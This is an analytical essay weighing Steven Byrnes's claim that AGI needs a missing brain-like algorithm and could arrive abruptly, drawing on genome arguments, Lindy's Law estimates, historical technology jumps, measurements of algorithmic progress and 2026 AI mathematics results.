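Byrnes starts from the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. It consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. He regards the cortex as more or less one learning algorithm, which begins in a random state and learns vision, language and planning from experience. A genome of about 25,000 genes has to encode the design of the whole brain as well as the rest of the body. Little evolution separates humans from chimpanzees, and people invented farming, science and rockets without any change to the brain's design.

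He concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that works in any field, and that LLMs don't have it. He thinks AI companies make up for this with enormous amounts of computing power and engineering.

A person learning to operate an unfamiliar robot by remote control, for example, gets much better within a few hours, and nobody has to gather training data or run a research project first. Many people who expect LLMs to reach AGI think AI will eventually do that research project. Byrnes thinks a real AGI would not need it.

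He also thinks LLMs get nearly all their power from imitating human text, which raises them quickly to the level of existing human knowledge but offers no clear way past it. Deaf children in Nicaragua who grew up without a grammatical language invented one, but Byrnes doubts that an LLM trained without grammatical text would. He compares the missing algorithm to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. Getting such a system to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but getting it far beyond that takes little more.

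| Quantity | Byrnes's guess | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware to train and run a human-level AI | About one consumer gaming chip | A large data center for today's leading LLMs |
| Compute for training | 1,000 times less than for the LLMs of 2022 | About 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 |
| Research needed to go from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence | 0–30 person-years | Millions of person-years in *AI 2027*, by Byrnes's reckoning |
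| Time needed for that research | 0–2 years | |
| Arrival of the new paradigm | Probably 5–25 years from June 2025 | |

Thirty person-years is 15 people working for two years. Byrnes presents all these figures as guesses. Given the state of the research, he doubts that anyone will succeed in under five years, but he notes that LLMs went from not existing in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023.

He argues that AGI requires an idea that today's AI lacks, that someone could find it fairly soon, and that its effect would be abrupt. Any of these claims could be true without the others. The evidence from biology is mostly relevant to whether such an idea exists.

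### What the size of the genome shows

The human genome has about three billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, which takes two bits to record:

3 × 10⁹ × 2 bits = 6 × 10⁹ bits = 0.75 gigabytes

An adult brain has very roughly 100 trillion (10¹⁴) connections. Recording one bit about each would take about 17,000 times the genome's information capacity, so genes cannot specify the connections one by one. They must supply general rules for growth and learning, and experience must determine much of the rest. This is good evidence that a fairly compact program can produce general intelligence.

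But the genome's small size doesn't show that LLMs lack anything, because they come from compact programs too. The fair comparison is between the genome and the code that trains a model, not the huge trained model. One commenter on Byrnes's post estimates that a 30-page guide could convey the core of a modern LLM.

The 0.75 gigabytes also leaves out what the genome relies on. A fertilized egg contains the machinery that reads DNA, and ordinary chemistry folds proteins and helps guide growing nerve fibers without any gene describing the process. A programmer would have to write out whatever part of this matters for learning. In information theory, the length of the shortest description of something depends on the language, and switching languages adds at most the length of a translator. Here the translator would be a simulation of the relevant chemistry. Byrnes might reply that it could be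 very short if most of the chemistry in cells only keeps them alive, but nobody knows how long it would be.

The environment also contributes information. Humans with essentially modern brains lived for tens of thousands of years without farming, let alone rockets. Those inventions required large populations, teaching and, for rockets, centuries of written science. This weakens the claim that the brain's algorithm produced them by itself. It weakens the forecast less, because a new AI could read what earlier generations wrote.

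Even if the algorithm is short, finding it may be very hard. There are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰, or about 10²⁴⁰⁸, possible files of 1,000 bytes. Researchers don't search blindly, but a program's length puts no useful limit on how long it takes to discover. Byrnes himself points out that after decades of work, neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of the cortex, and that none has led to a simulation with practical uses.

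Some of his critics doubt that the idea is still undiscovered. A commenter quotes Beren Millidge, who has worked in neuroscience and AI, as saying that AI models have "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". The commenter also notes that several alternatives to the transformer, the network design behind most LLMs, perform about as well but not much better, and infers that most gains come from scale. That inference is weak, since these alternatives learn from similar data in similar ways and may share a limitation that the brain doesn't have.

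Cannell (2023), in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, argues more broadly against a large undiscovered improvement. Neural circuits evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and distant lineages arrived at similar solutions. AI researchers have since rediscovered those solutions, so a radically better one would have to be very rare and very hard to find. Cannell also cites video games, where programmers have quickly learned to use nearly the full capability of each new generation of hardware. He considers a sudden leap possible but unlikely.

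Cannell and Byrnes disagree greatly about computing power. Cannell estimates that training a human-level AI takes 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP, based on the brain's activity over about 30 years. Byrnes's figure, a thousandth of GPT-4's, is 2 × 10²². Suppose a small team has ten high-end chips, each performing 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At full speed, Byrnes's figure would take them

2 × 10²² ÷ 10¹⁶ = 2 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 23 days

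By Cannell's estimates, training on home hardware would take between three years and three centuries. If he is right, training the first such system will require a data center, so someone working at home is very unlikely to do it. An undiscovered algorithm could still exist, but a large company would be the most likely to use it first.

### Would weaker versions come first?

Byrnes associates the best-known objection with Paul Christiano, who debated the speed of AI progress with Yudkowsky in 2021. The objection is that if a much more powerful way of building AI existed, somebody would probably have found it already, because people rarely overlook hugely profitable technologies for long.

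Byrnes concedes that such cases are rare but offers a few, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. The suitcase is a weak comparison, because companies weren't spending billions of dollars a year trying to improve it. The chain reaction depended on earlier advances in nuclear physics, and Byrnes suggests that AI may need a similar advance in understanding.

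A stronger version of the objection allows for a new algorithm but predicts that inferior versions of it will come first. Byrnes lists many ways AI could surpass a human brain, such as running faster, having more neurons and copying itself. Christiano argues that developers can use these advantages before their system reaches human level, to compensate for what it still does badly. An inefficient early version could therefore be valuable in a data center long before a better one ran on a gaming chip.

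For example, suppose the first useful version needs 1,000 times as much compute as Byrnes expects. That is about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same as GPT-4, so a large company could easily afford it. If the compute required then halved every eight months, as Epoch AI estimated for language models, removing the thousandfold inefficiency would take

8 × log₂ 1,000 ≈ 80 months

People would have almost seven years to notice. Byrnes rejects this kind of comparison because, he argues, much of the measured progress in LLM algorithms comes from their dependence on data and compute and would not apply to brain-like AI.

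The two views imply very different paths for the economy. Christiano has predicted that world output will double over a four-year period (about 19% growth a year) before it first doubles in a single year. Byrnes expects no such warning and thinks superintelligence could appear in a world much like today's, before its developers have started using the system for their own work.

His main reply is that progress would be gradual only if something held the new AI back for years after it became impressive, and he can't think what that would be. A brain-like AI with a vital part missing would probably be worse than today's LLMs at everything, so few people would notice it until it was almost finished. If developers got stuck, they could look for the missing tricks in around 100,000 existing neuroscience papers.

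Commenters suggested that the brain's algorithm may combine many separate innovations, because evolution works through small changes, most of which have to be useful when they appear. If there are 20 innovations, a team that has found 12 might have an AGI that is mediocre or extremely expensive, and still have years of work ahead.

Another commenter replied with an analogy to the steam engine. Engineers developed it through a series of cruder machines that all worked, but someone who takes a modern engine apart and copies it piece by piece may not have a working engine until the last piece is in place. This is a good reply if researchers copy the brain. It is less persuasive if they start from existing AI and keep only the changes that improve it, which is how most AI development works.

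Go provides evidence both for and against sudden progress. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, AlphaGo Zero, a predecessor of AlphaZero, went from roughly the level of the world's thousandth-best player to somewhat above the best. Its total compute rose less than threefold in that time. But Go programs as a whole took years to pass through the human range, so a single run can make progress look much more sudden than it is for the field. The commenter who reported these figures estimates that going from skilled to strongly superhuman play takes 30 to 300 times as much compute if developers tune the system for each compute budget.

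Byrnes is probably right that a rival to LLMs would struggle for attention at first. But investors are already funding alternatives, including Yann LeCun's company, and any developer whose algorithm showed an early advantage over LLMs would have strong reasons to try it with more chips. Byrnes's case for an abrupt change depends on extra chips bringing almost no benefit until the algorithm is nearly complete.

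### What the proof of the Riemann hypothesis changes

Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis to show that a valuable idea can stay undiscovered despite huge rewards. This conjecture from 1859 concerns the zeros of a function that helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. A proof would earn a $1 million prize, but nobody had found one. Byrnes added that the proof might still turn out to be simple, since many proofs that look elegant in hindsight took a lot of work to discover.

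Seventeen months later, on November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the entire proof passed two independent checking programs. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines.

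The episode supports Byrnes on one point, that there can be very little warning. In August, Claude had raised a known lower bound in a related question about the function's zeros from 41.6% to 67.2%. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes Anthropic as saying it did not expect those techniques to lead to a proof. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the hypothesis was no closer to being solved.

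In October, the mathematician Terence Tao suggested that humans and AI together might make further progress around 2050. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that superforecasters gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium Prize problem by the end of the year. People who know a problem well may therefore be unable to tell that its solution is weeks away, and the same could be true of a missing idea in AI.

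The evidence for a *simple* hidden idea is much weaker. The rapid shortening fits Byrnes's remark about hindsight, but 76,000 lines is still a lot. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation for human readers but leaves one essential estimate unproved.

The proof also doesn't seem to rest on one deep new principle. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador used Claude to map the proof's steps onto 35 fields of mathematics. He found that the steps spread over the equivalent of 12 fields and that 29% of the links between steps joined different fields, both the highest figures among the five proofs he compared. Zador is not a mathematician and sorted the steps automatically, so the map is rough. As far as mathematicians can tell so far, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics. If AI research is similar, the missing piece might be an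 unusual combination of known techniques rather than a simple core.

A proof is also a poor model for a learning algorithm. A proof that lacks one essential step establishes nothing, but a learning algorithm with a missing part often still works, only less well, so the analogy can't answer Christiano's objection about weaker versions. Mathematicians also know exactly which statement they want to prove, while there is no agreed test for AGI. They can check an attempt by computer, but AI researchers may have to train a large system to find out whether an idea works.

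The proof does make it more plausible that AI systems could make discoveries. Byrnes expected LLMs to remain helpful research tools, like Google or programming software, and thought it was unclear how they could get much beyond existing human knowledge. That now looks too pessimistic, at least in mathematics. The proof also weakens one of his reasons for thinking AGI needs a new paradigm, although his defenders could say that Claude mostly recombined what humans already knew.

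Months before Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Maria Masullo showed other mathematicians a 900-page draft proof written without AI, which they are still checking. If it is correct, people could have come up with the idea without AI, and AI's main advantage was speed.

It is uncertain how well the skill carries over to AI research. Yudkowsky called the hypothesis the obvious "coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI, but Williams points out that AI's ability might not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding. Still, many ideas in AI research can be tested, which favors AI systems. If Byrnes is right that training takes only a gaming chip, they could test thousands of candidate algorithms cheaply, which would make them more likely to discover the advance.

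Byrnes replies that he isn't sure he cares who makes the discovery, since his concern is what happens afterward. But who makes it matters a good deal for a forecast. If AI systems find the new paradigm, its date depends on how quickly LLMs improve. It will also arrive in a world that already has AI capable of original research, which would make it a smaller shock than a discovery in a basement.

### How soon a new paradigm might come

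Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026) responds to people who conclude that AGI must be far away because they think LLMs can't become AGI. It makes a simple estimate using Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted *t* years will typically last about *t* more.

The rule follows from assuming that we are equally likely to be at any point in a paradigm's life. If the paradigm lasts *T* years in total, the fraction that has already passed, t ÷ T, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The paradigm will survive at least *s* more years if T is at least t + s, which means that the fraction is at most t ÷ (t + s). So

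P(lasts at least s more years) = t ÷ (t + s)

P(successor within s years) = s ÷ (t + s)

The transformer dates from 2017, so it was nine years old in 2026. The chance of an equally important successor within three years is 3 ÷ (9 + 3), or 25%. This estimate changes a great deal if the count starts from an earlier year.

| Starting point | Age in 2026 | Wait for a 25% chance | Wait for a 50% chance | Chance within ten years |
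|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers and LLMs (2017) | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 53% |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years | 38% |
| First neural networks (1950s) | About 70 years | 23 years | 70 years | 13% |

The right row depends on how different AGI will be from today's AI. Alexander thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning. He says LeCun also expects the first AGIs to stay within deep learning (the first row), while Gary Marcus expects them to combine insights from deep learning with something else. Someone who thinks neural networks are the wrong approach would use the last row.

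The formula uses only age, and the starting point is easy to manipulate. Reasoning models date from 2024, so the same rule gives them a 25% chance of a successor within eight months. Byrnes, by contrast, relies on his knowledge of the research. The formula gives only about a 38% chance that a successor to the transformer will take between 5 and 25 years, and about 37% for a successor to deep learning, so by saying "probably" Byrnes is claiming to know more than age alone can tell us.

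A successor also might not lead to AGI. If one in three paradigms as important as the transformer would be enough, a 25% chance that the next one arrives within three years means about an 8% chance that it arrives in that time and leads to AGI.

Alexander says progress could be slower than the rule suggests, because the easiest discoveries may already be gone, or faster, because the number of AI researchers has grown enormously and AI can increasingly help them. Developers spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT scaling up. They now have the chips, so he thinks a company willing to bet on a new paradigm could quickly train it at a large scale.

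A commenter on Byrnes's post gives another argument for a fairly early date. In 2025, about $200,000 bought as much computation as, by one rough estimate, a human brain performs in a lifetime. The commenter expected the price to fall to around $30,000 within five years, which would let many more groups experiment at that scale. Even so, the commenter gave AGI only about a 20% chance within ten years if progress with LLMs fizzles out. That is well below the 53% and 38% in the table, partly because it is a forecast of AGI, not just of a new paradigm.

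### Needed, soon and abrupt

Alexander's estimate doesn't support a sudden jump. He expects AI companies to stay with LLMs for as long as spending more on them brings results. If the results stop, he predicts a few months of confusion while the companies try proposals they already have, after which progress will continue from where LLMs left off at about the same rate. On this view, a new idea may be necessary and may come within a few years, but it will hardly change the trend lines.

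Kokotajlo and his colleagues expect LLM-based systems to bring an abrupt change by automating AI research, without anyone having to find a hidden algorithm first.

To estimate the chance of the full scenario, one has to multiply:

P(needed) × P(soon, if needed) × P(abrupt, if needed and found soon)

Suppose someone gives a 60% chance that AGI needs a new paradigm, accepts Alexander's 25% chance of one in the next three years, generously assumes it would be sufficient, and gives a 20% chance that its effect would be abrupt. The result is 0.6 × 0.25 × 0.2, or 3%. Over ten years, replacing the 25% with 53% gives about 6%. The 60% and 20% are only illustrations, and Byrnes would put both much higher. Raising each to 90% would make the ten-year figure 43%, so the disagreement is mostly about whether LLMs are enough and whether weaker versions of the new paradigm would give warning.

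## Have large jumps happened? Technology history and measured AI progress

The nuclear chain reaction, one of Byrnes's examples of an idea that people overlooked, is also a famous case of an expert dismissing a technology too soon. On September 11, 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who hoped to get power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in London, read about the speech in the newspaper. He later recalled waiting at a traffic light soon afterward when he realized that an atom struck by one neutron might release two. Each of those neutrons could strike another atom, and the reaction would grow by itself.

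Nuclear power took years of further work after Szilard's idea, though that story makes it seem to go from impossible to obvious within days. Szilard did not know which element could sustain a chain reaction, and the ones he suspected, including beryllium and indium, could not. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the first clear evidence that uranium atoms split in December 1938, and in 1939 Szilard and others confirmed that the split releases extra neutrons. The first reactor, Chicago Pile-1, needed extremely pure graphite to slow the neutrons down. It started on December 2, 1942, with about 330 tons of graphite and more than 40 tons of uranium metal and oxide, and produced half a watt.

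The idea therefore came nine years before the machine, and physicists could measure their progress in between by tracking *k*, the average number of new reactions that each reaction causes. Enrico Fermi's team got about 0.87 from a test pile in 1941. At that value, a burst of reactions shrinks by three quarters within ten generations (0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.25). In Chicago they got 1.0006, which is enough for the reactions to keep growing. The improvement was steady, but only people who knew *k* could see it before a reactor worked.

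The story supports Byrnes's view that leading experts can miss what is coming. It gives less support to his guess that a new AI paradigm would need at most 30 person-years of research once it showed promise. He could fairly answer, though, that an algorithm doesn't need tons of graphite.

### Jumps worth a century of progress

One story cannot show how often such things happen. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reported on a search by AI Impacts for sudden jumps in technology, which it calls discontinuities. AI Impacts took a measure such as the size of ships, worked out its past trend, and expressed each jump as the number of years by which progress came early:

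size of jump = (new record − record expected from the trend) ÷ yearly progress on the trend

If the longest bridge span had been growing by 5 meters a year and a new bridge beat the expected record by 600 meters, the jump would equal 120 years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts counts jumps of 10 to 100 years as moderate and those of at least 100 years as large. It also judges whether a jump is "robust", meaning a clear break from the earlier trend.

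AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* covers 38 trends from 21 case studies. Twenty trends had at least one moderate or large jump, and 15 had a large one. Grace counted ten events that were both large and robust.

These figures exaggerate how common jumps are. AI Impacts (2019) had no formal procedure for choosing cases and looked for technologies that seemed likely to have jumped, so it treats its results as a loose upper limit on the rate for similar technologies. *A prior for technological discontinuities* examined a separate sample of 50 technologies and found big discontinuities in 12. If a third of those passed a stricter test for being large and robust, as its author supposed in a comment on the post, the rate would be 8%, compared with 32% of the trends AI Impacts studied.

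Only some of the large jumps came from new ideas. The atomic bomb did, and so did a 1987 superconductor that worked at much higher temperatures than earlier ones. But the *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in 1858, set its record for size mainly because its designer and investors chose to build something far bigger than anyone had before. The first nonstop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was a jump partly because only a complete crossing counts, so years of gradual improvement in range showed up all at once.

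Whether a technology made a large jump also depends on the measure. The atomic bombs of 1945 released thousands of times as much energy per kilogram as TNT, but they did not make explosive power cheaper. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, and the two bombs dropped on Japan had the power of roughly 36,000 tons of TNT. That is more than $50,000 per ton, far above the price of TNT.

In AI, a higher score may similarly come from a new algorithm, an unusually large training run, or a test that gives no credit until a system can do the whole task.

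### Which changes made language models more efficient

Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods had cut the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to identify the individual changes behind this estimated reduction in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025).

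They began with ablation experiments, replacing one component of a small transformer at a time and measuring how much more compute the model then needed to predict text equally well. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the tested changes together, including the transformer design itself, made training 7.9 times as efficient as with an LSTM, a leading type of language network before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains gives a factor of 21.7, so some of them must overlap.

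A factor of 7.9 is far below 22,000, so the team trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grows with scale. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of accuracy, but only a 29th to reach a higher one. The benefit of most other changes did not grow this way. A transformer without later improvements stayed about the same distance behind a modern one at every size.

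This breakdown comes from extending the curves to typical 2023 training budgets. Because the gains multiply, each share is a fraction of the logarithm of the total gain.

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of training text | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else in the reconstruction | 2.6-fold | 12% |
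| All together | About 3,360-fold | 100% |

Two changes account for 88% of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. This is the best evidence in AI that a single discovery can matter more than a decade of small improvements.

It is still an extrapolation, because the largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), while GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020. A small error in the LSTM's curve becomes a large one at that scale, and somebody might yet find settings that make LSTMs scale better. The total is also below the earlier estimate by a factor of 6.5, which may be due to better training data or many small changes that the experiments left out.

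### Why a big idea can look small at first

Researchers often find that a model's error falls as a power of the compute *C* used to train it, once they subtract the part that no amount of training can remove:

error = A × C^(−a)

Suppose a new method has a larger exponent, *b*. To find how much compute it saves, one asks how much it needs to match the old method. The answer is that the saving grows in proportion to

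C^(1 − a ÷ b)

If *b* is one and a half times *a*, for example, the exponent is 1/3, and the saving grows tenfold whenever compute grows a thousandfold. A method that saves a factor of 2 at 10¹⁶ FLOP then saves a factor of 20 at 10¹⁹ and 200 at 10²². A researcher with only a few chips would have rejected a method that doubles the compute needed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, even though it cuts the compute needed to a fifth at 10¹⁹.

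This partly supports the sudden-breakthrough argument, because the decisive idea may already exist in some paper whose small experiments looked unimpressive. The absence of an obvious candidate is therefore weak evidence that there isn't one. But an idea of this type helps only people with a lot of compute, and they would see its advantage grow as they scaled up. Byrnes, by contrast, expects an algorithm that is vastly better on a single gaming chip. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of the field's discoveries may have improved efficiency only about 20-fold.

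Scale also makes progress harder to measure. If developers keep using the same transformer but train it with more compute each year, its efficiency relative to an LSTM keeps rising, even without new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the efficiency of one modern type of transformer rises about 63% a year relative to an LSTM but does not rise relative to an ordinary transformer. Davidson concludes that if much of algorithmic progress works this way, automated researchers might make much slower progress when they cannot also increase training compute.

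Other small experiments found a larger role for accumulated improvements. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined publicly known training methods from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public text collections from each year. Better data improved efficiency 12-fold and better models 3.7-fold. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 44-fold in six years, or a little under twofold a year. They warn that small models benefit unusually from clean data, and that many model improvements were valuable mainly because they made larger training runs possible.

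The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, has a similar history. Contestants have set 77 records and made training 31 times faster, an average gain of under 5% per record. 4o4-ai's *Evidence on AI R&D progress from NanoGPT* singles out one early record, a new optimizer called Muon, as a breakthrough, but some other deep ideas came dozens of records later. The list leaves out failed attempts, so it makes the search look easier than it was.

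### Estimates of the yearly rate

Estimates of how fast AI methods improve range from about twofold to 60-fold a year.

| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Training on text, small models, 2019–2025 | About 1.9-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Training on text, at the scale of each year's notable models, 2012–2023 | About 2.1-fold |
| Epoch AI's 2024 estimate | The same, from hundreds of published models | 2.8-fold |
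| Ho and colleagues | Performance across many benchmarks | About 6-fold |
| MIRI | Cheapest training run to match each level of ability, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold |

The sixfold figure comes from Ho and colleagues' *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts models and benchmarks on a single scale to compare systems that were never tested on the same benchmarks. At that rate, the compute needed for a given ability halves about every 4.6 months. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) is about developers matching abilities that others have already reached. This is easier than getting there first, because they know what is possible and can train on a stronger model's answers.

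The estimates differ partly because the higher ones include post-training, the work developers do on a model after it has learned to predict text, while the three lower ones do not.

Such fast progress also makes it hard for AI to produce a discontinuity in AI Impacts' sense. On a trend that rises threefold a year, even a moderate jump of ten years would require a single change to bring a gain of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000-fold. The transformer's 352-fold gain equals only a little over five years of progress on that trend. That comparison is slightly unfair, because the transformer is part of the trend. The other changes in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction come to about 9.5-fold over 11 years, or 23% a year. At that pace the transformer's gain equals about 29 years of progress, which would count as a moderate jump, though the full gain appeared only after years of growing budgets.

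### The sudden fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI published a record that seems to show a much sharper break. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that the best way to follow AI progress is to measure how well models predict data they have not seen. The measure, log-perplexity or pretraining loss, averages the surprise over every token (a word or piece of a word):

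loss = average of −log(probability the model gave to the correct token)

A lower loss is better. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37% for the correct token, and a loss of 0.69 corresponds to 50%.

OpenAI measured the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. A drop of that size would take almost seven years at the old rate and less than a year at the new one. The usual scaling laws predict that progress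 should slow as loss falls.

The individual results help explain the break, because the slow line consists of one large step followed by a long pause. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and GPT-4 lowered it by 0.08, about as much as the old trend line falls in three and a half years. The loss then changed little for almost three years, until GPT-5.3, as Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

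gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, explains the pause and the later fall together. OpenAI had trouble scaling up pretraining for two years while its research continued and its supply of chips grew. When it solved the problem, around March 2026, it could apply two years of ideas at once and train several larger models in quick succession. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the first of these models as two years of research coming to fruition. On this account the acceleration comes from many ideas and more compute arriving together, and the steep line should flatten when the backlog runs out. gw doesn't claim to have proved this, only that other explanations should have to beat it, which seems right.

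The measurement itself has problems. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artifact, and OpenAI admits that its test sample is small. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4. If the new tokens are longer, each one is harder to predict, which could hide some progress during the flat years. That change alone would not produce a fall in 2026.

Loss also misses much of the progress made during the pause. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general scale of capability. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining. The reverse has now occurred too, since METR found no break in capability indexes to match the one in the loss. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ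 in how much they gain from writing longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

Reasoning models are the strongest recent example of a single idea changing the trend in AI progress. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that reasoning models were worth a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, or about two years of progress at a rate of threefold per year. But Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a programming test that gives models five attempts and no outside tools, possibly because developers had not targeted such conditions in their reinforcement learning.

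### Kaplan's account of progress at Anthropic

Anthropic replied with its own loss curve in December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. That is under five times the compute used to train GPT-4, so training compute can explain only a small part of the difference in capability between these models and GPT-4.

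This rules out the simplest version of the view that AI companies just buy progress with bigger training runs. Compute still matters, and Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. It is also unclear whether the gains came from a few discoveries or hundreds of refinements, since "algorithmic progress" covers both.

METR attributed most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to help from AI. The pseudonymous AI writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suggests that it came instead from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic may have begun later than OpenAI. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. If nostalgebraist is right, forecasters have mistaken the effects of one idea at two companies for two separate accelerations. This fits the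 timing well, but both companies' trends are noisy, and both explanations could be partly true.

### From under 1% to 70% in eight months

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small, game-like environments without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and rules, and reach the goal efficiently. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while the leading AI models scored below 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to results from ARC Prize that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

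Scores on a test like this can rise abruptly without any abrupt change in the models. Suppose an environment requires 20 correct decisions in a row. A model that gets each decision right 80% of the time succeeds in about 1% of attempts (0.8²⁰), while one that is right 98% of the time succeeds in about 67% (0.98²⁰). The second model makes a tenth as many mistakes per decision, which is a big improvement, but it could come from steady progress, and the score would barely move for most of the way.

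The software around the model also matters. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, so almost 30 points depended on the setup rather than the model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 79% on the standard setup at about the same time. If one secret discovery caused the rise, either both companies found it separately or it leaked from one to the other. It seems more likely that general improvement carried both models past a threshold.

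### The mathematics of autumn 2026

The mathematical results looked even more like a sudden breakthrough. On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error. Later that month, OpenAI solved half of a Millennium Prize problem by releasing a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

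*New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model made headway on roughly 9% of them. Open problems accumulate for decades, so the first system that is slightly better than previous ones in the right way will be able to solve many of them. OpenAI also published all the results on one day, which made the progress look more sudden. The number of results per month could well fall once the easier problems are solved, even if the models keep improving.

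The breadth of the results makes it less likely that they came from a trick that works on only one kind of problem. OpenAI links them to a general improvement in its models, since they began when pretraining loss reached about 0.76. But nobody knew in advance that 0.76 would be the level that mattered, as Eliezer Yudkowsky observed when OpenAI published the record. A measure of progress can therefore change fairly smoothly while the next model's abilities still surprise people.

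Some of the work also drew heavily on existing ideas. The five outside experts who accepted the Yang–Mills proof, including Douglas and Gross, complained that it did not properly credit the human research it rests on. Quanta Magazine describes AI-assisted searches that raised the record for the rank of an elliptic curve, a measure of how rich its rational solutions are, from at least 29 to at least 32 between August and November. The searches used a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, so that advance came from applying an old idea with much more effort.

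### What the companies have not published

None of this rules out a large new idea inside the AI companies. The leading companies do not publish full recipes for their best models, and Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction stops in 2023, before reasoning models existed. When METR investigated Anthropic, the company said its redactions protected "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". At least some of what Anthropic knows is therefore valuable and unknown to its rivals. That knowledge could be one important algorithm or a long list of practical details.

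Similar results at competing companies make it less likely that one of them has a decisive secret. But a major discovery might give its owner a lead of only a few months, because staff who change companies take ideas with them. Outsiders would then see several companies speed up at around the same time and could easily mistake the breakthrough for ordinary progress.

The companies could settle much of this without revealing their methods. They would need to train models with their 2023 and 2026 recipes at several levels of compute, remove the main changes one at a time, and publish only the resulting gains. If one unnamed change accounted for most of the total gain, the case for another sudden breakthrough would be much stronger.

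## The argument that the laws of physics allow AGI

Anyone who forecasts when AGI will arrive assumes that it can exist. Many AI researchers see no need to argue for this, but several physicists and philosophers have tried to show that the laws of nature permit AGI. A few others have tried to show that it is impossible.

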